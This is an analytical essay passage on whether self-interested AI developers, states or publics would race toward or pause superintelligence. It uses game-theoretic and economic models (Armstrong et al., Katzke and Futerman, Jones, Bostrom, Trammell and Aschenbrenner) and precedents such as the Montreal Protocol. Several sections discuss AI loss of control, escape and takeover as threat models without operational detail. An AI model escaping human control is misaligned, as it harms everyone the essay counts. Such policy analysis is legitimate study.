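American law requires companies that sell shares to the public to describe their risks. Anthropic devoted 93 of its filing's 335 pages to risks, Boston 25 News reports, and warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, devoted 38 pages to risks when it listed in June.

In the quoted passages, Anthropic mostly treats such dangers as threats to its business. It warned that its systems might develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, which could lead to accidents, regulation and a damaged reputation. It also warned that a serious accident at any leading developer could turn the public against the whole industry. A list of risks to shareholders is meant to cover such threats, and these warnings fit Miller's model well. Investors have a selfish reason to want safeguards against an accident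 that ruins the company but leaves the economy standing, because they would lose money, and the threat of lawsuits gives them another. Neither gives them a reason to pay extra for protection against an accident that nobody would survive. As thezvi puts it, Anthropic might kill everyone, but in that case "the stock and the bond perform identically".

According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, Anthropic told investors in a draft that safety work takes a lot of resources, has unclear returns and competes with computing power and staff for funds. The draft gave no figure for safety spending. Anthropic had said separately that safety took about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research during a sample week in July.

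The shares opened 34 per cent above the offer price, so the warnings didn't put buyers off, but the buyers may not have reasoned as Miller predicted. Many may have taken the warnings for legal caution. Others may have accepted the founders' claim, in a letter to shareholders, that Anthropic exists largely to help the world avoid AI's dangers, and thought that their money would make a catastrophe less likely. Better evidence of danger might change the minds of both groups, but it wouldn't change the mind of Miller's investor, who already believes in the danger and buys anyway.

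## Why rival developers race, and when they would rather stop

Miller's small investor can ignore his own effect on the danger, because somebody else would buy the shares if he didn't. A leading AI developer can't reason this way so easily, because it has only a few rivals and its actions may change theirs. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, helps show when self-interested rivals would race and when they would stop.

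### Two developers

Suppose two developers could each build a superintelligent system, and each has to decide whether to race or pause without knowing what the other will do. Winning the race is worth 10 and losing it is worth nothing. A catastrophe is worth −20 to each developer. If both pause, each gets 4, perhaps from selling the systems it already has. Racing carries a risk p of catastrophe, whether one developer races or both do.

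A developer that races alone gets 10 if nothing goes wrong and loses 20 if there is a catastrophe, so its expected payoff is 10 × (1 − p) − 20p, or 10 − 30p, where p is the probability of a catastrophe. If both race, each has an even chance of winning and expects 5 − 25p. A developer that pauses while its rival races can't win, but a catastrophe would still hurt it, so it expects −20p.

| What a developer expects | p = 2% | p = 10% | p = 30% |
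|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| It races alone | 9.4 | 7 | 1 |
| Both race | 4.5 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| It pauses alone | −0.4 | −2 | −6 |

If the risk is below 4 per cent, both developers prefer the race to a joint pause, so they have nothing to negotiate about.

At a risk between 4 and 20 per cent, the developers face a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects held in separate rooms. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both keep quiet than if both betray. At a risk of 10 per cent, a developer whose rival pauses gets 7 by racing and 4 by pausing. If the rival races, the developer gets 2.5 by racing and −2 by pausing. Both therefore race and expect 2.5 each, although they could have had 4 each by pausing. Promising each other to pause wouldn't help, because each would gain by breaking the promise.

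Above 20 per cent, the game becomes an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. At 30 per cent, a developer gets more by pausing with its rival (4) than by racing alone (1). A joint pause is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side would gain by changing its choice alone. But a joint race is also an equilibrium, because a developer that expects its rival to race loses less by racing too. Each may race only because it expects the other to, the kind of self-fulfilling competition Fisher and Severini describe.

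The developers are equally selfish in all three cases. In the third, each should pause only if it is confident enough that the other will too, and the confidence it needs falls as the danger grows. If the risk is 25 per cent, a developer should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 71 per cent likely to do the same. That threshold falls to 54 per cent when the risk is 30 per cent, and to 22 per cent when the risk is 50 per cent.

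These results depend on assuming that a second racer adds no danger. If one racer created a risk of 30 per cent and two created a risk of 50 per cent, a developer whose rival was racing would get −7.5 by joining and −6 by staying out. A selfish developer would then pause whatever its rival did.

### How careful to be

Developers that race can also decide how many precautions to take. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled this choice in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing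 one.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is close to zero, the only equilibrium is for every team to abandon all precautions.

For µ = 2, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

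| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Less enmity makes the race safer in every case. More teams usually make it more dangerous, and the first row shows why. A team that cuts safety makes a disaster more likely only if it wins. One of two equal teams wins half the time, but one of five wins only a fifth of the time, so cutting safety adds less to the risk of disaster it faces.

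More teams can lower the risk, however, when each team knows only its own capability. The weak teams then take most of the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. If µ is 5 and e is 0.5, increasing the number of teams from two to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to about 1 per cent.

The effect of information surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Suppose e is 1, the leader is 0.3 ahead in capability, and everybody knows it. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up would cut its own safety to just under 0.2 and overtake, because even a small chance of success would be better than losing. The leader therefore cuts its safety to 0.3, so that the runner-up could overtake only by giving up safety altogether, which would make a disaster certain. The leader wins, but with a 70 per cent chance of disaster, whereas a lead of 1 would have allowed it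 to be completely safe.

Inspections could still calm a race, depending on what they reveal. A leader has a reason to hurry if it learns that its rival is only slightly behind, but a reason to stop if it learns that the rival has stopped, at least in an assurance game. An inspection that revealed both the rival's position and its decision to stop might do some harm as well as good.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust and favouring kinds of research in which skimping on safety brings little advantage. But their model assumes that no team can drop out and that a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy. Both assumptions leave out the reasons a selfish developer might have for stopping. Nobody knows what value of µ fits AI.

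### Whether a race between states defeats itself

In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended developing human-level AI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that such a project would defeat its own purpose. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. These two assumptions make a race look necessary.

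From these assumptions they derive three dangers. The first is war. If superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear weapons, that country would have a strong reason to attack its rival's data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. A state could avoid this danger in only three ways:

- Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence would do, but then they wouldn't be racing, and it would have no reason to race either.
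- It might keep the project secret, which would be very hard for a project of this size.
- Its rivals might hold back from attacking because they expected to win themselves, but then the race would be so close that nobody had time to spare for safety.

Good security wouldn't solve the problem, because a rival that couldn't keep up by stealing the research would have more reason to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

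The second danger is losing control of the system. Gradual improvement would give rivals time to catch up, so a decisive advantage probably requires very fast progress. Fast progress leaves little time to develop new ways to control the system, and older methods may fail on a much more capable one. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but they point out that a system able to defeat the world's armies could also destroy the state that built it.

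The third danger arises even if the system is perfectly obedient. Whoever controlled it would have the same advantage over their own country's courts, legislature and army as over foreign enemies. They could use that advantage to end democracy in the United States, even if Americans had begun the race to protect it.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face an assurance game. They argue that if any of these outcomes has a non-negligible chance of happening, both states would prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and neither would build it if it trusted the other not to.

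The last step doesn't follow, because players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer joint restraint to a joint race. At a 10 per cent risk in the two-developer example, both would rather pause together than race together, but each would still race if it were sure that the other would pause. The race is an assurance game only if the dangers of racing alone outweigh the rewards. Katzke and Futerman give good reasons to think they might, since a lone racer could also face an attack or lose control of its system, but the risk has to be large enough, not just more than negligible.

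One of their examples shows how trust could change a state's decision. Suppose American leaders see a 10 per cent chance that their own system would escape control and threaten human survival. They also see a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they don't, and they consider a Chinese success as bad as a loss of control. A government concerned only with national survival would build the system. But if an agreement lowered the chance of China building one to 5 per cent, the same concern would lead it to stop.

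Such an agreement requires each side to monitor the other, which can reveal military secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman consider this the main reason arms control is rare. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about an agreement on superintelligence, because a project would need huge data centres that are easy to see from outside and to tell apart from most civilian computing. They concede that this could change if developers learned to train such systems on fewer computers or spread the work over many sites.

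### The reply that a rival's lead is worse

The cadets and staff Chalmers met at West Point did not expect their government to prevent a singularity, because they thought prevention would only make a foreign power more likely to build the first machine more intelligent than people. On this reasoning, Chalmers added, such a machine would be risky for the United States if Americans built it, but far riskier if China did. Vinge had dismissed bans on similar grounds.

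In the two-developer example, a developer whose rival races does better by racing too, at any level of risk short of certainty. But this argument, like Vinge's, is strongest against one country stopping alone.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought a treaty between rivals to stop racing would be extremely unstable. In a 2024 passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, he argued that governments that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see that if they fell a few months behind, they might never catch up. Each would be tempted to break the treaty and would fear that its rival was about to do the same.

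The same post quotes Hunter Ash, who made a related point in 2026 by comparing superintelligence with nuclear weapons. A country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, and the threat of retaliation deters attacks. If superintelligence is as dangerous as its critics believe, building it is equivalent to firing a nuclear weapon. A country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with if its rival secretly built a system and managed to control it. Ash concluded that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

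The post, whose author teaches philosophy, replies that the figure depends on how bad doom is. If nothing happens when both sides pause, racing alone is worse than a joint pause once p exceeds

W / (W + D)

where W is the value of winning and D is the cost of doom. If doom is only as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50 per cent, as Ash says. If doom is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 per cent, and if it is 99 times as bad, it is 1 per cent.

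The payoff from losing to a rival doesn't appear in this formula, because a developer deciding whether to break a joint pause compares the pause with racing alone. But the fear of losing does increase the trust that a pause requires. Suppose that in the two-developer example, losing safely had a payoff of -10 instead of 0. A joint pause would still become stable at a risk of 20 per cent, but at a risk of 30 per cent, each developer would need to be 70 per cent sure that its rival would keep to the pause, instead of 54 per cent. Ash and Aschenbrenner are therefore right that fear of a rival makes restraint more fragile, though a stable pause remains possible.

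Personal interests can also raise the value of winning. A reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* observed that for someone who expects to die of old age, building superintelligence quickly could mean living more or less forever instead. If this raised the value of winning from 10 to 40 in the two-developer example, the developers would keep racing until the risk reached 60 per cent. If, on the other hand, pausing were worth 7 instead of 4, it would become stable at a risk of only 10 per cent.

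### How bad a catastrophe has to be

Two recent models let the rivals' chances of winning depend on how fast they go. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the RAND Corporation, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) imagine two countries that can develop human-level AI at a normal or an accelerated pace. The country that gets there first receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost, c, for the extra danger. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance x of being first, which is below one half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

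(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

and an assurance game if c is larger. The left side is what a country gains by accelerating against a cautious rival. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.2, accelerating raises the chance of being first from 50 per cent to 80, and that extra 30 per cent of a prize of 8 is worth 2.4. Cooperation can then be stable if the danger costs each country more than 2.4.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, any of which might be the last. In ordinary repeated games, players often cooperate because they fear future retaliation. But the arrival of human-level AI ends this game, so retaliation is a weak threat if the end is near.

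Suppose accelerating is worth 2.4, the harm from the danger is 1, and each country commits to one pace for the whole race. If the technology has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, an agreement to keep to the normal pace holds as long as caution gives each country about 0.16 more per round than accelerating would while they wait. If the chance is 50 per cent, caution has to give 1.4 more. For commercial developers, caution may not bring even the smaller advantage, since customers usually pay more for a better product that arrives sooner. In another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) suggests that dangers that accumulate during the race could also create conditions for cooperation.

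Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* how bad a catastrophe must be before a self-interested state would pause. In their model, a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, while a state that wins after pausing has none. If two states are equally capable, racing against a rival that pauses raises the chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. The table gives the thresholds that follow from their formulas, as multiples of the value of a safe win.

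| Two equally capable states | Cost at which a joint pause becomes stable | Cost at which each pauses whatever its rival does |
|---|---|---|
| Loser gets nothing, little uncertainty about who will win | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser gets nothing, twice as much uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser gets 30% of the prize, little uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

A catastrophe that killed everybody would presumably cost a state more than 1.6 times what it could gain by winning, so these thresholds aren't demanding, though they are harder to meet if one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both took the same approach, there is little uncertainty, and the loser gets nothing. If a catastrophe costs between about 1.4 and 3.6 times a safe win, the leader pauses and the trailing state races, each regardless of what the other does. The trailing state races because this raises its chance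 of winning from 12 per cent to 38. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion", because the leader's caution gives its rival an opportunity, and the less careful state may end up building the system.

The pause in the model is also easier to accept than a ban, because the states that pause still develop superintelligence, one of them still wins, and enough care removes the risk entirely. A government might agree to such a pause but refuse to give up superintelligence for good. The paper is a preprint, and two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

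Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more likely because governments increasingly fear a loss of control. Their evidence includes scientists' warnings since 2023 and the safety institutes that several governments then created. This shows that officials are more worried than before, but creating an institute is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a race. The evidence doesn't show how a government would weigh a catastrophe against the chance to lead.

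They also concede that a state isn't a single player. The United States elects a president every four years, and a party that wants to keep power may gain from a policy that makes the country less safe in the long run.

### What each side believes

In the two-developer example, motives make the most difference when the risk is between 4 and 20 per cent. Suppose each developer cared about the other's payoff as much as its own. A joint pause gives them 8 between them, while any race gives them 10 − 50p, so both would prefer to pause once the risk passed 4 per cent, and they would no longer face a prisoner's dilemma. Below 4 per cent, caring about each other would change nothing, because even altruists would race. Above 20 per cent, selfish developers can also pause together, although altruists would find it easier because they wouldn't mind coming second.

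A change of belief can have the same effect. Two selfish developers who thought the risk was 10 per cent would race, but if better evidence convinced both that it was 30 per cent, they would be willing to stop, provided they trusted each other. If the evidence convinced only one of them, the other would still race. The convinced developer would then race too, despite its greater fear, because its payoff would be −2.5 if it raced and −6 if it stopped alone.

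*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have both put the risk of an AI takeover at 10 per cent or more. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that the risk isn't zero, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that it is probably not negligible. These remarks fit all three games, because what a given risk implies depends on how the speaker values winning, losing and waiting. They are also weak evidence of what a rival will do, because a developer that wants others to slow down has a reason to sound worried even if it plans to continue. Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that breaking a promise may damage a state's reputation, but that this matters little when the state's survival is at stake.

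Beliefs about the rival can keep a race going even when both sides have the same view of the danger. If two developers both put the risk at 30 per cent, but each thinks the other puts it at 10, both will race and each will expect to lose 2.5. If both paused, each would get 4. They would each need convincing evidence of what the other believed, but neither would have to become less selfish or more afraid.

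## Whether a self-interested public would choose to stop

Rivalry can lead developers to build a system that each of them would rather nobody built. To consider self-interest without rivalry, suppose that a single decision-maker controls all AI development and acts in everybody's self-interest. With no rivals, this decision-maker only has to work out whether people would be better off with the technology. It might make them much richer and help them live longer, but it might also kill them all.

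### What growth is worth

Let v be the value of life at its present standard, and b the value that faster growth would add. If the total risk of extinction is R, people who take the gamble have a 1 − R chance of a life worth v + b, and otherwise get nothing. They should take it if

(1 − R) × (v + b) > v

which means that the risk has to be below b/(v + b).

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, puts v, the value of a year of life relative to a year's consumption, at about 6 for the average American. Economists usually value a year of life in the United States at around $250,000, and average annual consumption is around $40,000.

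The value of b depends on how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. Economists call this the curvature of utility and measure it by relative risk aversion, which appeared as θ in the formula for interest rates. If θ is 1, utility is logarithmic, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. If it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

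Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year for 40 years, which multiplies it by about 55. With logarithmic utility, b is 4, and people should accept a risk of up to 4/10, or 40 per cent. With a risk aversion of 2, b is only about 0.98, and they should accept up to 14 per cent. Even infinite consumption would barely change the second figure, because b could never exceed 1. This example assumes that people get the growth and face the risk all at once, and that their consumption would never rise without AI.

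Jones's first model uses the same values but lets the decision-maker choose when to stop. Each additional year of AI-driven growth raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a small risk of extinction. If that risk is 1 per cent, the expected loss is 1 per cent of a year of life, which is worth 6 per cent of a year's consumption. This is less than the 10 per cent gain, so another year of growth is worthwhile. But people value their lives more as they get richer, and they should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

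With logarithmic utility, people should stop after 40 years, by which time they have run a 33 per cent risk of extinction. With a risk aversion of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have run a 4 per cent risk. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, they should never start, because the first year's risk is equivalent to losing 12 per cent of a year's consumption and the year's growth adds only 10. People who disagree about the yearly risk by one percentage point can therefore disagree about whether to choose 40 years of rapid growth or none. Jones says that he made up both risks for the example.

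### Infinite wealth and longer lives

Jones's second model treats extinction as a risk that people run once, when they first use the technology. Without the technology, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, and 1 per cent of people die every year. The table gives the highest risk that people should accept.

| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
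|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

With a risk aversion of 2, people should refuse even infinite wealth if the risk is above 7.1 per cent. This limit is half the one in the simple illustration, because people now lose ordinary growth if the gamble goes wrong.

Jones leans towards the lower rows because, if risk aversion is 1 or less, people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption, which he finds unappealing. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds a similar dividing line in a different model. When risk aversion is above 1, a planner tolerates very little risk of extinction, however fast AI makes the economy grow. But economists estimate risk aversion from people's behaviour at ordinary incomes, which doesn't show how much a person would value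 being 55 times richer, let alone infinitely rich.

Longer lives change the answer much more than wealth does. To a selfish person, dying in a catastrophe and dying of cancer are equally bad, so a lower risk of one can make up for a higher risk of the other. In Jones's model, halving the yearly death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Because he discounts the future by 1 per cent a year, the extra years make life worth about a third more. That would justify a 25 per cent risk of catastrophe even if nobody got richer.

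The calculation attributes the longer lives entirely to AI. If ordinary medical research would eventually have provided them anyway, the benefit of taking the risk would be smaller. Jones also leaves out the possibility of making AI safer by spending money or waiting, and he counts a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. He acknowledges that many people feel extinction is worse, and they would accept less risk than his table shows.

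### Why companies would go faster

The public can also learn about a technology before adopting it widely. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a society that can adopt a new technology in some industries before others and learn about its dangers over time. They conclude that the society should adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later.

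Learning is especially valuable when people can't undo the harm. Suppose a technology is worth 100 to society if it is harmless, but there is a 20 per cent chance it will do permanent damage of 200. Adopting it now has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200, or 40. If waiting a year reduces the benefit by 10 but reveals whether the technology is dangerous, the expected value of waiting is 0.8 × 90, or 72. Society should wait, even though adopting the technology immediately would be better than never adopting it.

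A company that received the whole benefit but bore only a tenth of the damage would adopt now, because that would be worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 20, or 76, compared with 72 for waiting. The company and the public are equally self-interested in this example and agree about the danger, but they disagree about when to start because the company can leave most of the damage to other people. If society could withdraw the technology in time to limit the damage to 20, the public would also want to start at once.

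Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster productivity growth in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly, if the potential damage is large and rises in proportion to productivity. But for a company that doesn't pay for the damage, faster growth is only a reason to adopt the technology sooner.

They also find that a rule treating every industry alike would help but generally wouldn't be enough. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, they tentatively suggest combining a tax on machine learning with restrictions on its use in particular industries.

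But companies don't receive all the benefits of their products. If AI cured a disease, many patients would value the cure at far more than they paid. A public that expected much longer lives might therefore want some research to go faster than companies would choose. Acemoglu and Lensman's argument for going slower is strongest where the harm companies can ignore outweighs the benefit they can't charge for.

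### Whether going faster could be safer

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that stopping isn't the obvious choice even for people who only want to survive, because existing technology is already dangerous. If nuclear weapons and engineered diseases carried a constant 0.1 per cent annual risk of ending civilisation, there would be a 63 per cent chance of a catastrophe within a thousand years, and a catastrophe would be practically certain over a long enough period.

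In the first model, the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is. Civilisation can then survive in the long run only if the risk eventually falls towards zero, and faster progress shortens the dangerous stages before it does. If those stages lasted 100 years at 0.1 per cent a year, the total risk would be about 10 per cent. At twice the speed, they would last 50 years and the total would be about 5 per cent. People might reach the most dangerous technologies sooner and conclude that progress was making them less safe, but the dangerous stages would also end sooner.

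Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect a safer future because richer people buy more safety. A family that can barely afford food gains little by giving some up to reduce a remote danger, while a rich family can give up a second holiday without much regret and has a more enjoyable life to protect. The yearly risk may therefore rise while people are relatively poor and fall once they are rich enough to make large sacrifices for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", by analogy with pollution that rises and then falls as a country develops.

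In their main model, civilisation has a chance of surviving forever only if risk aversion is above 1. Otherwise, people value additional consumption too much to ever reduce the risk quickly enough. The same risk aversion that leads Jones's public to refuse to gamble for greater wealth also makes a richer public willing to pay for safety.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example uses a risk aversion of 1.5, growth of 2 per cent a year and a present risk to civilisation of 0.1 per cent a year. The risk starts to fall in about 25 years, and civilisation has a 65 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, which is small compared with the risks people attribute to superintelligence. People would be safer without AI that provided those ten years of progress if it had more than about a 1 per cent chance of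 destroying civilisation along the way.

The argument for speed is therefore weaker if the main danger comes from building a technology rather than living with it. If building superintelligence carried a 10 per cent risk no matter when people did it, they could avoid that risk only by never building it. If building it sooner left less time to make it safe, speed would raise the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the risk from building a technology "transition risk" and accept that the effect of speed on it is ambiguous. In the 2025 version of their paper, they still conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

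Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their paper isn't an argument against regulating risky technologies, although a business commentary, 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), took it to mean that risk "is outrun" and that slowing down is usually a mistake. Their reason is that much of the benefit of growth in their model comes from strict regulation arriving sooner. Their result also assumes that every technology speeds up together. If AI sped up while the methods for controlling it advanced at their old pace, faster progress could make survival less likely, as one of their examples shows.

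Their main model also assumes that somebody weighs safety against consumption sensibly on behalf of everyone. *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an early draft, includes the objection that fear of conquest can drive countries to develop dangerous technology however rich they are. This objection applies to real governments, but not to the decision-maker in this thought experiment, who has no rivals to fear.

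Thorstad, who also doubts the intelligence explosion, made a different objection to the early draft. According to *Summary*, a forum post about his paper, he pointed out that the draft made danger depend on consumption, but the worst risks probably come from new technology. The 2024 version makes danger depend directly on technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this answers his objection.

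### Rich and poor, old and young

People have different amounts to gain and lose, so the public doesn't have a single interest. Jones notes that poor people would accept larger gambles, since extra consumption is worth more to them. Suppose everyone has a risk aversion of 2, and AI would raise everyone's consumption by 10 per cent a year. In Jones's first model, someone with half the average American's consumption values a year of life at 2.5 years of their own consumption, and someone with twice the average values it at 13. If the yearly risk is 1 per cent, only the richer person should refuse. At 2 per cent, the average American should refuse too, but the poorer person should still accept. In reality, the owners of AI companies might get most of the gains, which would give poor people less reason to take part.

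Age matters even more if AI can extend life. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people who are already alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that medicine developed by a superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. Launching the system then increases life expectancy as long as

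(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. The inequality holds if x is below about 97 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure assumes that people value a year in the distant future as much as next year. Bostrom's later models discount future years, often by 3 per cent a year. At that 3 per cent rate, the highest acceptable risk would fall to about 44 per cent. If the system couldn't stop ageing and gave people only 20 more years, they should accept no more than a one-in-three risk, even without discounting. Bostrom adds that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them immediately.

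People might also do better by waiting until the system is safer. Bostrom compares them to a heart patient who can have a risky operation now or wait for a better surgeon, but may die while waiting. In many of his models, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it fully, because researchers can learn most about safety once they can test the actual system.

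Self-interest gives young people more reason than old people to support a longer pause. Suppose one more year of safety work would reduce the risk from 20 per cent to 17. A young person with a 0.1 per cent chance of dying during that year would raise their chance of reaching the new era from 80 per cent to about 83. An old person with a 10 per cent chance of dying that year would lower theirs from 80 per cent to about 75. Even if they agree about the danger and both want to live, the young person should vote to wait and the old person to launch.

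Family ties can narrow this difference. Bostrom points out that an old person may prefer a later launch for a grandchild's sake, while a young person may prefer an earlier one for a grandparent's. He suggests that these preferences may roughly cancel out. Even if they do on average, they would bring the two groups' views closer together.

### People who can't vote

Bostrom's calculation deliberately leaves out people who don't yet exist, and they have no vote either. A delay of 50 years would deprive many living people of their only chance of a much longer life, but people born in 500 years would lose little by it and could benefit greatly if it made extinction less likely. Bostrom acknowledges that someone who counted future generations could favour very long delays, as he argued himself in 2003.

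A living person risks more by waiting than humanity does. In Bostrom's simplest model, a living person has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, so a year's delay is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a safe launch by more than about 2.5 per cent. Humanity loses its future only if a catastrophe ends it during the delay. If the yearly risk of that is 0.1 per cent, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, an improvement in safety one twenty-fifth as large would justify waiting. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* also finds that selfish people who value their own survival should take bigger risks than would be best for humanity. Better safety techniques might therefore encourage them to go ahead sooner, and so wouldn't always make extinction less likely.

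If waiting isn't possible, counting future people can raise the acceptable risk as well as lower it. When Jones put more weight on the future in his second model, keeping risk aversion at 2, the highest acceptable risk fell from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent for infinite consumption without longer lives. If AI also halved the death rate, the highest acceptable risk rose from 30 to 91 per cent, because future people would live longer too. Part of this rise comes from assuming a constant birth rate, which means longer lives make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, Jones finds that doubling everyone's lifespan would justify a risk of up to 50 per cent.

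Concern for future people may go beyond self-interest, but many voters have it. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom told a critic that he wouldn't endorse his paper's narrow standpoint all things considered, and he offered it as one part of a more complicated view.

### What people say they want

An opinion poll could show whether people want superintelligence, but not whether stopping would be in their interest. Bostrom writes that people's answers may differ from their interests because they disagree about how dangerous AI is or how good life would be afterwards, care about their relatives or people not yet born, misjudge their own interests, or give the answer that seems respectable.

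The wording of a poll would matter for the same reasons. People would have to guess the risk if asked "Should companies build superintelligence?", but not if asked "Should companies build it if there is a 5 per cent chance that it kills everyone and a 95 per cent chance that it cures ageing?" Someone could consistently answer no to the first question and yes to the second. Offering a delay as well as a ban would separate people who want to wait for a safer system from people who never want superintelligence.

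The mathematician Olle Häggström writes in *Full speed ahead* that he is 58 and finds the argument for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances, though on Bostrom's account his age should put him in more of a hurry than a healthy 20-year-old. He fears that AI may kill him before he is 65, and a selfish person of any age who thought this likely enough would want to stop.

Other people's guesses about what the old want can also be wrong. Bostrom cites a study that asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a remaining year they would give up for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most, and the people who made decisions on their behalf underestimated how much they wanted to keep their time. This suggests that many old people would value a longer life, but it doesn't show how large a risk to everyone else they would accept to get it.

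Even if the public agreed on the risk, self-interest could lead it either to build the system or to stop. Suppose everyone put the risk at 10 per cent, the minimum that Amodei and Musk have given for an AI takeover. By the figures in Jones's second model, selfish people with almost logarithmic utility should build the system for 10 per cent growth. With a risk aversion of 2, they should refuse unless they also expected the system to halve the death rate. If they could wait for a safer system, the young would have reason to wait longer than the old.

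## Restraint through changed incentives instead of changed motives

The public could try to slow AI developers without making them less selfish, by making further development unprofitable, as a tax can. People have given up or delayed valuable technologies before, and their reasons help show whether changing incentives could work for superintelligence.

### Technologies that people held back

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in most refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed this for years. DuPont, the largest of them, looked for substitutes but cut back the search around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely and customers had no reason to pay more for a replacement. In 1986, DuPont announced its support for international limits. The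 next year, two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and they later agreed to end it almost entirely.

DuPont still wanted profit, but the limits on CFCs created a market for substitutes it could sell. Countries had a reason to join the Montreal Protocol because members stopped buying CFCs from non-members, and from 1990 richer members helped poorer ones pay for the switch. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. They traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese government acted against illegal producers.

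In July 1974, Paul Berg and several colleagues asked fellow biologists to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different species, because they might create dangerous new germs. At a conference at Asilomar in California the following February, scientists replaced the moratorium with rules that required stronger containment for riskier experiments and prohibited a few. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants, so biologists could resume their work but could lose funding if they ignored the rules. The agency relaxed the rules within a few years, when the accidents people had feared didn't happen. The field lost only months, and genetically engineered insulin was on sale by the early 1980s.

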